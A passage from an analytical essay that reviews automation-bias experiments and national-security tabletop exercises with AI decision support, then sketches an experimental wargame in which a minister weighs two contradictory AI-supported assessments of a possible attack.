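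A calibrated person also accepts good advice, but the study provides little evidence about that. Kahn and colleagues expected the cadets to show less algorithm aversion than the public, but found nearly the same rates, 44.4 and 45.1 percent. Those figures may not measure aversion. The paper describes an analysis limited to trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, the analysis of the public contains 1,592 trials, and 702 people with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, would produce about 1,560 easy trials with advice, whether or not the AI agreed. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, saw the AI confirm it and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

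The cadets may still just have been harder to persuade. A stubborn group would look well calibrated in this experiment, because the advice was right only about half the time and a competent person gained nothing by following it. The cadets' attention to how well the adviser had been tested is evidence against pure stubbornness. Such attention is sensible outside the laboratory, but it did not help here because the researchers set the correctness of the advice at random, so an "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right.

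Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect errors of omission, because participants had no chance to revise their answers when the adviser stayed silent. Skitka's students made many such errors, and no training reduced them. The cadets' good result therefore covers only errors of commission, which training has been shown to reduce.

### What else is known about officers

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Other recent work deals mostly with attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko on trust in AI within the US military and a 2024 study of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow. According to their summary, the military participants trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how the armed forces should use and oversee it.

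The West Point cadets were similarly mixed in their opinions: they were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and see many beneficial uses for it, but also more likely to call it dangerous. Members of the public who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, whereas among the cadets those who disagreed led by 7 points. This is consistent with the cadets' lower rate of switching, but measuring attitudes cannot replace testing behaviour. Attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice in the adjusted analysis, and Skitka's students had followed an aid that they underrated.

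Officers also work in organisations that tell them how far to trust a machine. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also treats overreliance as a problem for whole institutions to prepare for, with harms that have ranged from false legal accusations to deaths.

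An officer who follows a procedure of this kind may show no personal bias, a distinction Kahn and colleagues make explicitly. If standing orders require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote the orders. The researchers propose testing this in experiments with teams, because a survey that people answer alone cannot reproduce orders, rank or a superior who has already made up his mind. Rank could increase or reduce trust in the machine. A junior analyst might be reluctant to question a system that the general favours, or might find it easier to doubt the software than to doubt a colleague.

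### From one adviser to two

When the aid and the gauges disagreed, Skitka's students followed the aid about two-thirds of the time, even though they knew that the gauges were always right. Skitka's two possible explanations are that people act on the machine's instruction without looking further, or that they see the contrary evidence and discount it. A minister with two contradictory papers is in a different position, because machines produced both and she can hardly overlook the contradiction. She should do better than the students if they failed to look, but seeing the conflict will not protect her if they looked and still preferred the machine.

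The aircraft experiments are harder to apply to conflicting assessments because they measure reliance by whether a person abandons her first answer. When two systems disagree on a yes-or-no question, a person who keeps her first answer accepts one system and rejects the other. The cadets' reluctance to switch suggests that they would tend to side with whichever system supported their first impression, but it cannot show whether they would have weighed the evidence or stopped considering it.

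A somewhat safer prediction is that officers like the cadets would probably favour a tested system over one still in development, since the cadets paid attention to how thoroughly an adviser had been tested. That preference would help a minister if the tests resembled the present crisis, but it would mislead her if the image-recognition model behind the attack paper had passed extensive tests on desert photographs and the brigades were now in a snow-covered forest. The experiments give no basis for predicting which system officers would favour if both had equally good credentials.

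Disagreement might even protect people from errors of omission. If only one of two systems raises an alarm, it directs attention to an event that staff with only the other system would have missed. But the alarm could be false, and Skitka's results suggest that people often act on false alarms without checking them. A second system may therefore replace some errors of omission with errors of commission. If two systems almost always agree for months, staff could also get out of practice at checking either one before the two finally disagree, as they could with a single machine that was constantly reliable. Both concerns are inferences from experiments with a single aid.

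## What have officials done in exercises with AI advice or contradictory information?

No published exercise appears to have given officials several AI-supported assessments that disagreed. In *Play to prevent*, a European Leadership Network commentary, Rautenbach (2025) called for many more wargames on AI decision support in nuclear crises, because much of what people think they know about it "rests on theory and historical analogy". The nearest exercises each contain one part of the minister's problem. In some, players had only one AI adviser. In others, they had gaps in their information and had to decide whether to risk collecting more. In still others, they faced a rival whose AI they did not understand.

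### British officials and an election classifier

Hughes and colleagues ran the exercise closest to this question on 24 January 2024, a tabletop with 16 senior officials from several British departments and agencies. The officials worked through a scenario about election security and received assessments supposedly based on AI. The discussion centred on the outputs of a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. The researchers invented the classifier and its outputs but kept them technically plausible. They wanted to know how much technical detail officials need before they will base a high-stakes decision on such intelligence.

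The officials examined the AI-based intelligence much more closely than they normally examine other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of a model that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroborating evidence that a person could follow, from either public or secret sources. Only a minority wanted technical details, such as how the model had performed before and how its developers had trained it.

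They also trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They saw its output as a good reason to start an investigation and a guide to what to look for next, but they would not take high-stakes action based on it alone.

If the minister shared this attitude, she would probably accept what the AI detected in both of her papers but doubt both conclusions. A model can detect field hospitals behind the brigades and last year's unit names in the radio traffic, and both findings can be true at once. The conclusions, "they will attack" and "this is a drill", are explanations of why the brigades are there. The papers contradict each other only in these explanations, so she would be disregarding the AI on the point she has to decide, and she would need a human analyst to interpret the same facts. She could also be wrong to trust the detections, since the model might have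 mistaken a field kitchen for a field hospital.

Officials who knew more about technology led the discussion, leaving others out of parts of it. One participant, who admitted to knowing very little about AI, "didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Another could not have decided without "prior expert discussion and assurance about the model". If the minister cannot decide by 15:00, the effect is the same as deciding against an alert.

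The finding of closer scrutiny is relative to the officials' usual practice. No second group received the same assessments without any mention of AI, so the exercise cannot show how much of the scrutiny was due to the AI and how much to the scenario.

### Human and machine sources in a nuclear crisis

An exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked players to consider human and machine sources side by side. The players, who included AI researchers and policy specialists, acted as national security advisers to a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. AI's role in nuclear command grew from round to round. It first merged several streams of data, then fed them into a decision-support algorithm, and finally helped to choose targets. In one round, an adversary attacked the decision-support system.

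Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), report that players discounted the AI tools' output and had more confidence in human sources. The researchers did not measure this difference in confidence and recommend studying it further.

Some players defended their preference for human sources, arguing that leaders have learned how much to doubt a human source but not an algorithm, and that only a person can explain a judgement. Several others warned that people may overestimate the accuracy of intelligence from human sources. Whether the preference was good judgement or algorithm aversion depends on the sources' error rates, and players complained that they had no comprehensive accuracy figures for the AI.

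The AI researchers asked whether the systems in the scenario were technically realistic. The policymakers could not tell, and distrusted the systems that were hardest to understand. The two groups also used "explainability" differently. Researchers meant a technical method for showing how a model works, while policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its conclusion. If a minister asks whether the image model behind the attack paper is explainable, she may therefore get a truthful "yes" and still find nobody who can explain its conclusion to her.

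Players were more comfortable with a tool for limiting casualties than with one that analysed the risk of escalation. The British officials similarly preferred using AI for detection rather than explanation. In both exercises, people were most reluctant to rely on AI to judge what an adversary intends or how it will react, which is the kind of judgement the minister's question calls for.

Some players were willing to leave the AI systems running during the crisis and check their outputs, but not to act on them. This is an easy way to learn about a system, although one crisis provides few cases for testing its accuracy. Technical players also distinguished between using an algorithm to suggest a hypothesis and using it to confirm one, and generally thought the first use was easier to defend. If the image model raises the possibility of an attack, the minister's staff still have to verify it.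 But if they already suspect an attack and run the model to confirm it, they may treat the same output as verification.

Players worried about data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data that an AI system learns from or receives. They worried most when policymakers relied on a single system that merged all the data. A leader using such a system would have no separate papers to compare, so she would lose one possible sign that something was wrong. Some players suggested going back to the last data they had trusted but were unsure whether that was technically possible.

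### An AI assistant in a Taiwan blockade

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise at the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, in which China blockaded Taiwan. The players were experts on technology and on the region, so their behaviour is better evidence about advisers than about leaders. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences.

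The experts immediately asked for more information about the system. They needed to understand the reasons for a recommendation before they could have any confidence in it, and they wanted to compare the system's advice with that of the human experts at the table. They treated its advice as they would another participant's and did not trust it automatically.

Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions down. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy defense secretary, had argued that AI-enabled systems can speed up commanders' decisions and make them more accurate. Both claims can be true, because AI may save analysts time but take up more of leaders' time. Suppose a language model cuts the work of reading a day's intercepts from five hours to ten minutes. If the minister and her staff then need 25 minutes to question each of two contradictory papers, the whole process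 takes an hour instead of more than five, but 50 minutes of that hour is the decision-makers' time.

The experts also considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials might distrust it from the start, but the public reaction could still push them towards a more aggressive response.

The article reports possibilities about groupthink that came up in discussion, not changes in how the group behaved. An AI adviser might challenge a plan that everyone favours, or add options that a tired group had overlooked. It might also make people agree too soon if they think it knows better. One expert compared having an AI in the room to having Henry Kissinger at the table. The effect probably depends on how much authority the group gives the AI. The experts in this exercise gave it little, so they did not test whether deferring to an AI makes a group agree too soon.

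Two systems that disagree would make it harder for a group to adopt "the AI's view", but they could divide the group by department. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect a department that builds and owns an AI adviser to gain influence, and they think the best-funded departments will build the most capable ones. If the attack paper came from the defence ministry's system and the drill paper from the foreign ministry's, officials might defend their own department's paper for reasons unrelated to the brigades. This is an inference, since the exercise had only one assistant. The article gives no number of players and no measurements of time, so its claim about slower decisions is based on what the organisers heard people ask for.

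### When collecting more evidence is a risk

Officials who doubt a report can ask for another photograph, but the aircraft that takes it may alarm the other side. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, from the Project on Nuclear Issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes exercises about this trade-off. The project ran them eight times in 2019 with nearly 150 people in total, ranging from senior policy experts with government experience to younger nuclear scholars and military operators.

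Each run used one of two scenarios. In the first, China was putting pressure on Taiwan, several American satellites had stopped sending images of the area, and US ships were getting false navigation readings. In the second, North Korea had taken 50 South Korean marines hostage and sent troops across the border. A technology team proposed ways to collect more information, and a policy team, playing senior officials who advise the president, voted on each proposal. Players therefore decided how to fill gaps in their knowledge and did not have to choose which of two reports to believe.

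| Proposed tool | Approved, China scenario | Approved, North Korea scenario |
|---|---|---|
| AI analysis application | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Small satellites | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Cyber espionage through unknown software flaws | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Uncrewed aircraft | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Uncrewed surface vessels | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Compact sensors placed on land | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Policy teams approved the AI application in eight of nine votes (89 percent) and the other tools in the table in 57 of 89 (64 percent). Nine votes are too few for a precise comparison, and they do not show that players would have believed the application's output. Policy teams mainly wanted to avoid provoking the adversary, and software can analyse existing data without entering another country's airspace.

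The policy teams attached conditions to these approvals. The application had to have been tested before the crisis, and operators had to have high confidence in it already. The United States should also share the results with allies, but not the methods. An ally would then receive an AI-supported assessment without knowing how it was produced, and if the ally's own system produced a different assessment, its leaders would have no way to find out why.

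Policy teams generally mistrusted unfamiliar technology and tended to assume it would fail, while technology teams expected it to work as intended. Policy players kept asking what they would learn from a risky tool that they could not learn from a safer one, and sent the technology teams away to do more "homework". The technology teams found some of this caution irrational.

Policy teams were at first sceptical of pseudosatellites (aircraft or airships that stay above one area for long periods). After talking to the technology teams, they approved them in all three votes in the China scenario and two of three in the North Korea scenario. Explanation could therefore reduce their mistrust, although the technology teams were also the ones proposing the tool.

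Players refused some of the information that would have been most useful. Policy teams tended to reject spying on an adversary's command systems, even when not knowing how the adversary made decisions was seriously hampering their handling of the crisis. The minister could face the same choice. Breaking into the neighbouring army's headquarters network might show whether the brigades will attack, but if the neighbour noticed, it might conclude that she was preparing to attack first. The British officials who asked for corroboration apparently did not have to weigh this kind of risk.

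Recent events also affected the players. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in 2019, one group spent much of its time on whether China would do the same. The organisers suspect recency bias, which means giving too much weight to recent events. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar risk that leaders will reject one AI system's output because a different system has just failed publicly. Officials who played an exercise now, soon after CNN's report on the Chinese ship, might trust AI less than they would have a few months earlier, even if the tools had not changed.

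The organisers present these exercises as a way to understand how people make decisions in nuclear crises, and did not design them to produce repeatable data. They conclude that great anxiety about escalation can complicate decisions and may even increase the danger.

### When the rival's AI is the unknown

The most controlled of these exercises is CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a pair of games in 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. They advised Green State, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with Green's nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The organisers had decided in advance that Purple would escalate, whatever the players did.

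The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same information, except about Purple's AI capabilities. One group's intelligence estimate described those capabilities, while the other's left them uncertain. The games therefore tested different levels of knowledge about a rival's AI, although CSIS sometimes describes them as a test of different levels of AI. CSIS proposes future games that would compare rivals with no AI, some AI or more AI. No players had an AI adviser of their own.

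In the first round, each player chose three responses to Purple's pressure from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, after Purple hit military sites in the allied country with missiles and killed four of Green's advisers, players chose a military response and which part of Purple's military network it should affect. By the third round, Purple had carried out widespread conventional strikes on both countries and was threatening to use nuclear weapons.

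Knowing about Purple's AI made no significant difference to most of what players did. In the first round, both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, and their responses were about equally severe on average. Later, the groups did not differ significantly in which part of Purple's network they targeted or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

The exception was the conventional response in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Players who did not know about it chose a more forceful response, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". CSIS suggests that these players used force to make up for what they did not know, and that states might in future escalate a crisis partly to test a rival's AI.

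This result is interesting but fragile. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups, and one was statistically significant. If the groups did not really differ and the six tests were independent, there would be about a 26 percent chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent threshold. Players also discussed their choices in groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced several others.

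Choices in the first round suggest the same thing. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest level of response, 1 on a severity scale of 1 to 6, ten times, while the uninformed players chose it four times. The uninformed players chose level 3 more often, 23 times compared with 14, which CSIS interprets as an attempt to probe Purple's capabilities. However, the same people made both sets of choices, so this is not independent confirmation.

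In the first round, the uninformed group also wanted more diplomatic contact with Purple and more surveillance to find out how Purple was using AI. Its members knew that surveillance aircraft or ships might look threatening, but thought the information was worth the risk. So under the same uncertainty, players favored questions and diplomacy while the crisis was still political, and greater force after large-scale fighting had begun. If contradictory papers have a similar effect, a minister who responds to them patiently before the fighting may respond quite differently once it starts. The games cannot establish this, because the players were uncertain about a rival's technology and did not have conflicting reports about its intentions.

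After the Carnegie experts received intelligence that China had removed humans from part of its decision-making, they also could no longer tell whether a person or a machine had chosen China's moves. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which people were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved. A leader who receives an assessment that a machine caused an incident could therefore respond more aggressively, even if the machine had malfunctioned.

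In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a game at George Mason University, a team playing China faced two US National Security Councils, one made up of people and one run by AI. The team attacked two Taiwanese island groups, Kinmen and Matsu, when it faced the AI council, but backed down against the human one. The organisers think this was because the AI council had signalled that it wanted to avoid confrontation, while the human council had seemed readier to fight. The players on the Chinese team were Americans, who may have reacted as Americans would. Even so, the AI council's restraint contrasts with the escalation in Kenneth Payne's games between language models, which suggests that the tendency to escalate depends on the model and the set-up.

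In a later game about the Arctic, AI played the adversary against defence attachés from NATO countries. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) warns that such systems can make a state behave too rationally and understate the influence of its leaders' psychology, its regime's incentives and political volatility. A model that drafts assessments might have the same weakness. If so, the minister's two assessments could disagree about the neighbour's plan but both assume that the neighbour is acting rationally.

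### Crises that AI causes

In several recent exercises, AI causes the crisis and players have no AI adviser, but they still have to act on doubtful evidence. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members after criminals had used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials could not reliably test the model, so they relied on its developer's account of the risks. They also spent time debating what they were facing because they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis. Players in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a series of seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, included former federal officials, academics and law students. They struggled to decide in time whether a foreign state was behind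 a mixture of protests, cyber intrusions and physical attacks. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), teams received ambiguous intelligence that an AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, and had difficulty working out how to verify it. Two days later, the institute held a workshop on nuclear command with more than 60 officials, technical experts and others. The workshop's published materials, *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), include discussion questions about false alarms and overreliance but no findings about behaviour.

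### Where players slowed down, asked for more or deferred

| Exercise | Players | What was uncertain | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 16 senior British officials | An AI classifier's outputs | Asked for corroboration and expert assurance, and used the outputs as leads |
| Wehsener and colleagues | AI researchers and policy specialists | AI decision-support tools | Preferred human sources, and in some cases left the AI running as a test |
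| Chivvis and Kavanagh | Technology and regional experts | An AI assistant's recommendations | Questioned the system and compared it with human experts |
| Project on Nuclear Issues | Nearly 150 policy experts, researchers and operators | Gaps in intelligence | Approved many tools with conditions, and refused intrusive ones |
| CSIS | 29 national security professionals | A rival's AI | Sought information early, and used more force later |

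Players who had AI advice most often responded by asking for more information about the system or for human evidence to compare with its advice. This took time, as did the arguments in the RAND exercises over what was happening and who was responsible. But doubt did not always make people slower or more restrained, as the third round of the CSIS games showed.

Players relied on people who understood the technology, and none of these reports describes a group that simply did what the AI recommended. The more technical officials led the British discussion, and technology teams persuaded policy teams to approve tools they had doubted. Wehsener and colleagues think their results would probably have been very different without AI researchers in the room, because the researchers knew which questions to ask.

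Relying on such people is sensible, but leaders must then decide whether to trust the interpreter instead of the machine. A minister who would question a classifier's score might accept the same score from a confident expert. If she receives two contradictory papers, she might hear from two experts, each of whom knows one system well, and side with the better speaker. Interpreters can also misreport what a computer shows, as Captain Rogers's crew did on the Vincennes.

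These exercises do not show whether the players' caution was correct. Hughes and colleagues report how officials reacted to the invented classifier but not whether its outputs were true in the scenario, so it is unclear whether they rejected good intelligence or sensibly refused to act on bad intelligence. The exercises are also less independent than they seem, since Andrew Reddie, for example, is an author of both *Under the Nuclear Shadow* and the report by Wehsener and colleagues.

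### Did the audience or the AI label make players cautious?

Hughes and colleagues warn that their participants may have changed their behaviour because they knew researchers were observing them, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. Officials have a reason to look careful when watched, especially in a study that Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned.

Being observed cannot be the whole explanation, because the players in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* also had an audience and approved the AI application more often than any other tool in the table. The subject of an exercise may matter as much as the audience. An exercise about trust in AI prompts people to discuss whether they trust it, while one about a nuclear crisis draws their attention to the danger of war. The comparison is loose, however, because the British officials were deciding whether to act on an AI's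 output and the American players whether to switch an application on.

Knowing that the source was AI may also have made players more sceptical. The experiments described earlier give this only limited support, because labelling an adviser as human or AI made little difference to the online workers or the West Point cadets. Those participants could only accept or reject an answer, while officials in an exercise can respond to an AI label by asking questions. One of the British interviewees feared that detailed information about an AI tool would instead lead decision-makers to give it too much weight and discard other sources.

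Players' lack of experience with the systems explains more of the results. The AI in the British and Carnegie exercises was hypothetical, so players had no track record to judge it by. Asking for corroboration would be just as reasonable with a new human informant. Policy teams in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* mistrusted many kinds of unfamiliar technology, but became more willing to use some of them after an explanation.

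Hughes and colleagues expect officials to demand less assurance as AI becomes more common, and Wehsener and colleagues think familiarity may reduce distrust. All the exercises that gave players an AI adviser took place before the Pentagon opened its chatbot portal to the armed forces in December 2025, so officials today may be less wary than those players were, and they could become too trusting. In the nine-country study of aircraft identification, people with moderate AI experience were the most likely to change their answers on an AI's advice.

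Another reason for doubt is that asking questions is easy in an exercise. Skitka's students showed that people who underrate a machine may still follow it when they are busy. The officials in the British exercise said they would not take high-stakes action on AI-based intelligence alone, but a discussion cannot show whether they would keep to that at 14:55, with no corroboration and the army waiting for an order.

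Even if officials did remain generally wary of AI, that would not help the minister choose between two AI-supported papers. If she discounts both equally, she is left with what she believed before reading them.

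## How should such an exercise be built, and what can it prove?

To learn how disagreement between AI assessments affects leaders, organisers need two things that most earlier exercises lacked. The first is a correct answer hidden from the teams, so that organisers can tell whether a team was right to doubt a paper. The second is a comparison group that faces the same crisis without the disagreement. The illustrative design below uses the minister and her two papers. Nobody has run it, and its results are invented.

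### The scenario and the papers

Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Experiences with SIGNAL*, describe nine steps for creating an experimental wargame, which organisers run many times under controlled conditions. Before designing the game, the organisers decide on the research question, what they will vary and what they will measure. For this exercise, the question might be whether a second AI-supported assessment that contradicts the first makes a team more likely to look for other evidence before acting.

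The organisers then write two versions of the ground truth. In one, the brigades will cross the border within two days, and in the other they are only holding a drill. Everything players receive without asking is the same in both versions, and only the evidence they can request differs. For example, a new photograph of the railhead shows ammunition trains in the attack version and empty wagons waiting to take the tanks home in the drill version. If half the teams get each version, teams that rely only on what they are given will be right about half the time, however well they argue. If the brigades were always holding a drill, a team that ignored every alarm would appear to have good judgement.

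Both papers are one page long, use the same layout and state medium confidence. The attack paper puts the chance of an attack at 80 percent, and the drill paper at 20 percent. Before the first session, the organisers show each paper separately to a few readers and rewrite whichever is clearly less convincing. A real language model can draft the papers, but the organisers should then keep the text fixed, because the model might write something different for the next team.

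| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 13:30 | The team reads a background file and makes its first estimate |
| 14:00 | The first paper arrives, and ten minutes later the team makes its second estimate |
| 14:10 | The second paper arrives, and ten minutes later the team makes its third estimate |
| 14:20 | The team may start requesting more evidence |
| 14:30 | Inject: the neighbour's ambassador calls the movements routine |
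| 14:45 | Inject: the army chief asks for a decision by 15:00 |
| 15:00 | The minister signs an order and gives her reasons |
| 15:10 | The debrief begins |

The injects have to be consistent with both possible scenarios. An ambassador would describe the movements as routine whether or not an attack was coming, so that message adds pressure without revealing which scenario is true.

From 14:20 the team can request the railhead photograph, which takes 20 minutes, or the past error rates of either system, which take five. It can also telephone the analyst responsible for a paper. The organisers write the answers beforehand so that every team gets the same ones. Slides by Andrew Reddie from a course at the disarmament school ISODARCO (2024) list "white cell" rulings among the problems of traditional wargames. The white cell is the staff who run a game and decide the results of players' moves.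 If the staff improvise, differences between teams may come from the staff.

Until 15:00 this is a tabletop exercise, because nothing the team decides changes the scenario. The organisers could continue it as a wargame afterwards.

### Players, secrecy and the debrief

Each team has a minister and four advisers. The organisers group players by background, then randomly assign players from each group so that every condition has a similar mix. Background may matter, since Kahn and colleagues report that West Point cadets' trust in algorithmic advice was better calibrated than the public's. If one condition happened to get most of the officers, its teams could look careful for that reason alone.

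The facilitator in the room should not know which version of events is true, since a raised eyebrow could give it away. Someone outside the room answers the requests.

For each estimate, all five members write down their own figures privately before the team discusses them and agrees on one. The private figures show whether the team changed its mind or the advisers gave way to the minister.

The debrief starts before anyone reveals the truth, with players writing down why they believed or doubted each paper and what they think the organisers were testing. If they learned the outcome first, some would falsely remember having suspected it all along. Their guesses about the purpose are useful because players who knew the exercise was testing their trust in AI may have been more careful than usual.

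### Four conditions

| Condition | What the team reads | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Single paper | The attack paper and an unrelated page of the same length | A baseline |
| Echo | The attack paper and another department's paper, which gives the same estimate from the same photographs | False corroboration |
| Conflict | The attack paper and the drill paper | Contradiction |
| Labelled conflict | The same two papers, each with a note on its provenance | Knowledge of where each paper came from |

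Teams with a single paper also get an unrelated page so that they have as much to read as the others. Without it, a difference between the single-paper and conflict conditions might arise because the conflict teams had less time to think.

In the echo condition, the second paper contains no new evidence, so a team that knew this would barely change its estimate. If teams go from 60 percent after one paper to 75 percent after its echo, they are treating the copy as confirmation. To test whether teams would react more strongly to real confirmation, the exercise would need a fifth condition, in which the second paper reaches the same conclusion from separate evidence.

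The provenance notes list the sources and their dates, the model and its version, and the person who checked the result. They also state whether the two papers share any source. Because the labelled and unlabelled conflict conditions differ only in these notes, comparing them isolates the notes' effect.

Within each of the two conflict conditions, the organisers also make the attack paper right in half of the sessions. Teams read it first in half of the sessions where it is right and in half of those where it is wrong. This makes four versions, so 44 teams in a condition would allow 11 teams per version.

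If image recognition always produces the alarm, the organisers cannot tell whether a team that acts on it trusts photographs more than radio traffic or fears an attack more than a false alert. They could separate these explanations with a second pair of papers, in which the photographs suggest a drill and the radio traffic suggests an attack.

### Measuring what a team does

Suppose a team starts at 30 percent, reads the attack paper's estimate of 80 percent and moves to 60. It has moved 30 of the 50 points towards that estimate, so its weight of advice is 0.6. It then reads the drill paper's estimate of 20 percent and moves to 50. This is 10 of the 40 points, so the weight is 0.25.

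The lower second weight looks like anchoring, but part of the drop is arithmetic. Even a team that gave its own view and both papers equal influence would move halfway towards the first paper and only a third of the way towards the second. To compare the papers fairly, the organisers need to work out how much each one contributed to the final estimate. Moving a quarter of the way to the drill paper leaves three-quarters of the team's previous position, and the attack paper supplied 60 percent of that position. The attack paper therefore has a 45 percent share in the final estimate, the drill paper 25 percent and the team's original view 30 percent:

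0.45 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.30 × 30 = 50

The attack paper may have had more influence because the team read it first or because it was more convincing. Swapping the order tests which explanation is right. If order was the cause, teams that read the drill paper first will give that paper the 45 percent share and finish at 38 percent on average. If content was the cause, the attack paper will keep its larger share and the teams will finish at 50 percent again.

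A team that starts at 30 percent and first reads an estimate of 20 is only 10 points away from it. If the team rounds its answers to the nearest ten, the weight it gives that estimate can only be 0 or 1. The background file should therefore leave most teams near 50 percent, so that both papers' estimates are about equally far from their starting point.

Weights show whether a paper influenced a team, but not whether that influence was justified. To assess that, the organisers can count a team as deferring if it acts on a paper's conclusion without obtaining any evidence beyond the papers. They record separately whether the team's order matched the truth, because the truth varies and a team can be right by luck after deferring or wrong after checking carefully.

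Holding off the alert without checking means different things depending on which papers the team received. A team given only the attack paper has dismissed a machine's warning, possibly out of algorithm aversion. A team given both papers may have deferred to the drill paper or given up on both. The written reasons and the debrief are the only way to distinguish these explanations.

The organisers also record the following:

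- Questions: what the team asks for, and whether it asks if the two papers share a source.
- Time: how long it takes to make its first request and to sign an order.
- Dissent: written objections, and how far the advisers' private estimates are from the team's.
- Action: a full alert, a partial measure such as cancelling leave, no alert, or no decision by 15:00.

Each of these is hard to interpret alone. A team may decide quickly because it is confident or because it is panicking. If the team reports 70 percent when its four advisers privately wrote 40 percent, the agreed figure reflects rank more than evidence.

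Software can record much of this automatically. SIGNAL, the nuclear escalation game that Whetzel and colleagues built at Sandia National Laboratories, logged players' actions, timing, trades and messages. By contrast, the ISODARCO slides criticize traditional games because their data is often collected only incidentally and then closed to other researchers.

Asking for estimates may change what teams do, since a minister who has to write down a number may think harder. To check, the organisers could have a few extra teams decide without giving estimates and see whether their orders differ.

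### How many teams it takes

Suppose 60 percent of teams defer when they have a single paper, and the organisers want to know whether disagreement cuts this to 30 percent. The usual standard is 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, which means the experiment would detect a real fall of this size four times in five and, if there were no difference, would wrongly report one about one time in twenty. This requires about 42 teams per condition, or 168 teams and 840 players across all four conditions.

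Smaller differences cost much more, as the same calculation shows.

| Difference between two conditions | Teams per condition | Teams for four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Deference falls from 70% to 30% | 24 | 96 |
| Deference falls from 60% to 30% | 42 | 168 |
| Deference falls from 60% to 45% | 173 | 692 |
| Correct decisions rise from 62% to 71% | About 430 | About 1,720 |

The last line shows how hard it is to prove that teams decide better. Suppose teams that defer are right half the time, and all other teams check the evidence and are right 80 percent of the time. Reducing the share of teams that defer from 60 to 30 percent would then raise the share of correct decisions only from 62 to 71 percent. An experiment with 42 teams per condition could show that disagreement makes teams check more, but would probably not detect the resulting gain in accuracy.

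Four conditions also allow six comparisons between pairs, so the organisers should choose the main one in advance to avoid reporting a difference that arose by chance. Testing all six, with a stricter standard to account for the extra comparisons, would take about 66 teams per condition.

The calculation counts teams rather than people because teammates influence one another. A cheaper study could give each person the papers and stop before any discussion. It would need only 168 people to detect the same difference, but it would not show how a minister and her advisers settle an argument.

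### The Hoover wargame

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a repeated, controlled game with experts, linked to the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme at Stanford. The 214 players, who had backgrounds in academia, intelligence, military service or government, formed 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a crisis set in 2026 between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait.

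In the first move, teams set rules for the use of a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers told each team that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew was well or poorly trained, assigning these conditions at random. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's recommendation, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The organisers also randomly assigned whether China then sought to escalate or to preserve the status quo. Because a team's first choices did not alter the second move, all the teams faced comparable situations.

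China's behaviour affected what teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect. If half of the 48 teams received each description, the game could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more in how often teams chose an action. An effect half that size would probably have gone unnoticed, so the result does not establish that experts ignore information about an AI system's accuracy.

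Teams' decisions in the two moves were also related. Those that chose aggressive actions in the first move did so again in 94 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for those that had chosen de-escalatory ones. Having 48 teams play two moves is therefore not equivalent to having 96 teams play one.

The Hoover game was designed to have no best choice, so it could not show whether any team was right. The minister's exercise has a hidden truth and can measure whether teams are right, but it would need 840 players, almost four times as many as the Hoover game.

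Online recruitment could supply the 168 teams, but few of the players would be officials. SIGNAL ran in a web browser and had an audience of thousands, but there were often too few people on the website at once to start a three-player game, and some players waited several minutes without getting one. Staff took turns on "play duty" to supply the missing players, and most of the sessions used for research came from paid participants. Whetzel and colleagues also acknowledge that people invest more time and attention in events they attend in person.

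### What a result would and would not show

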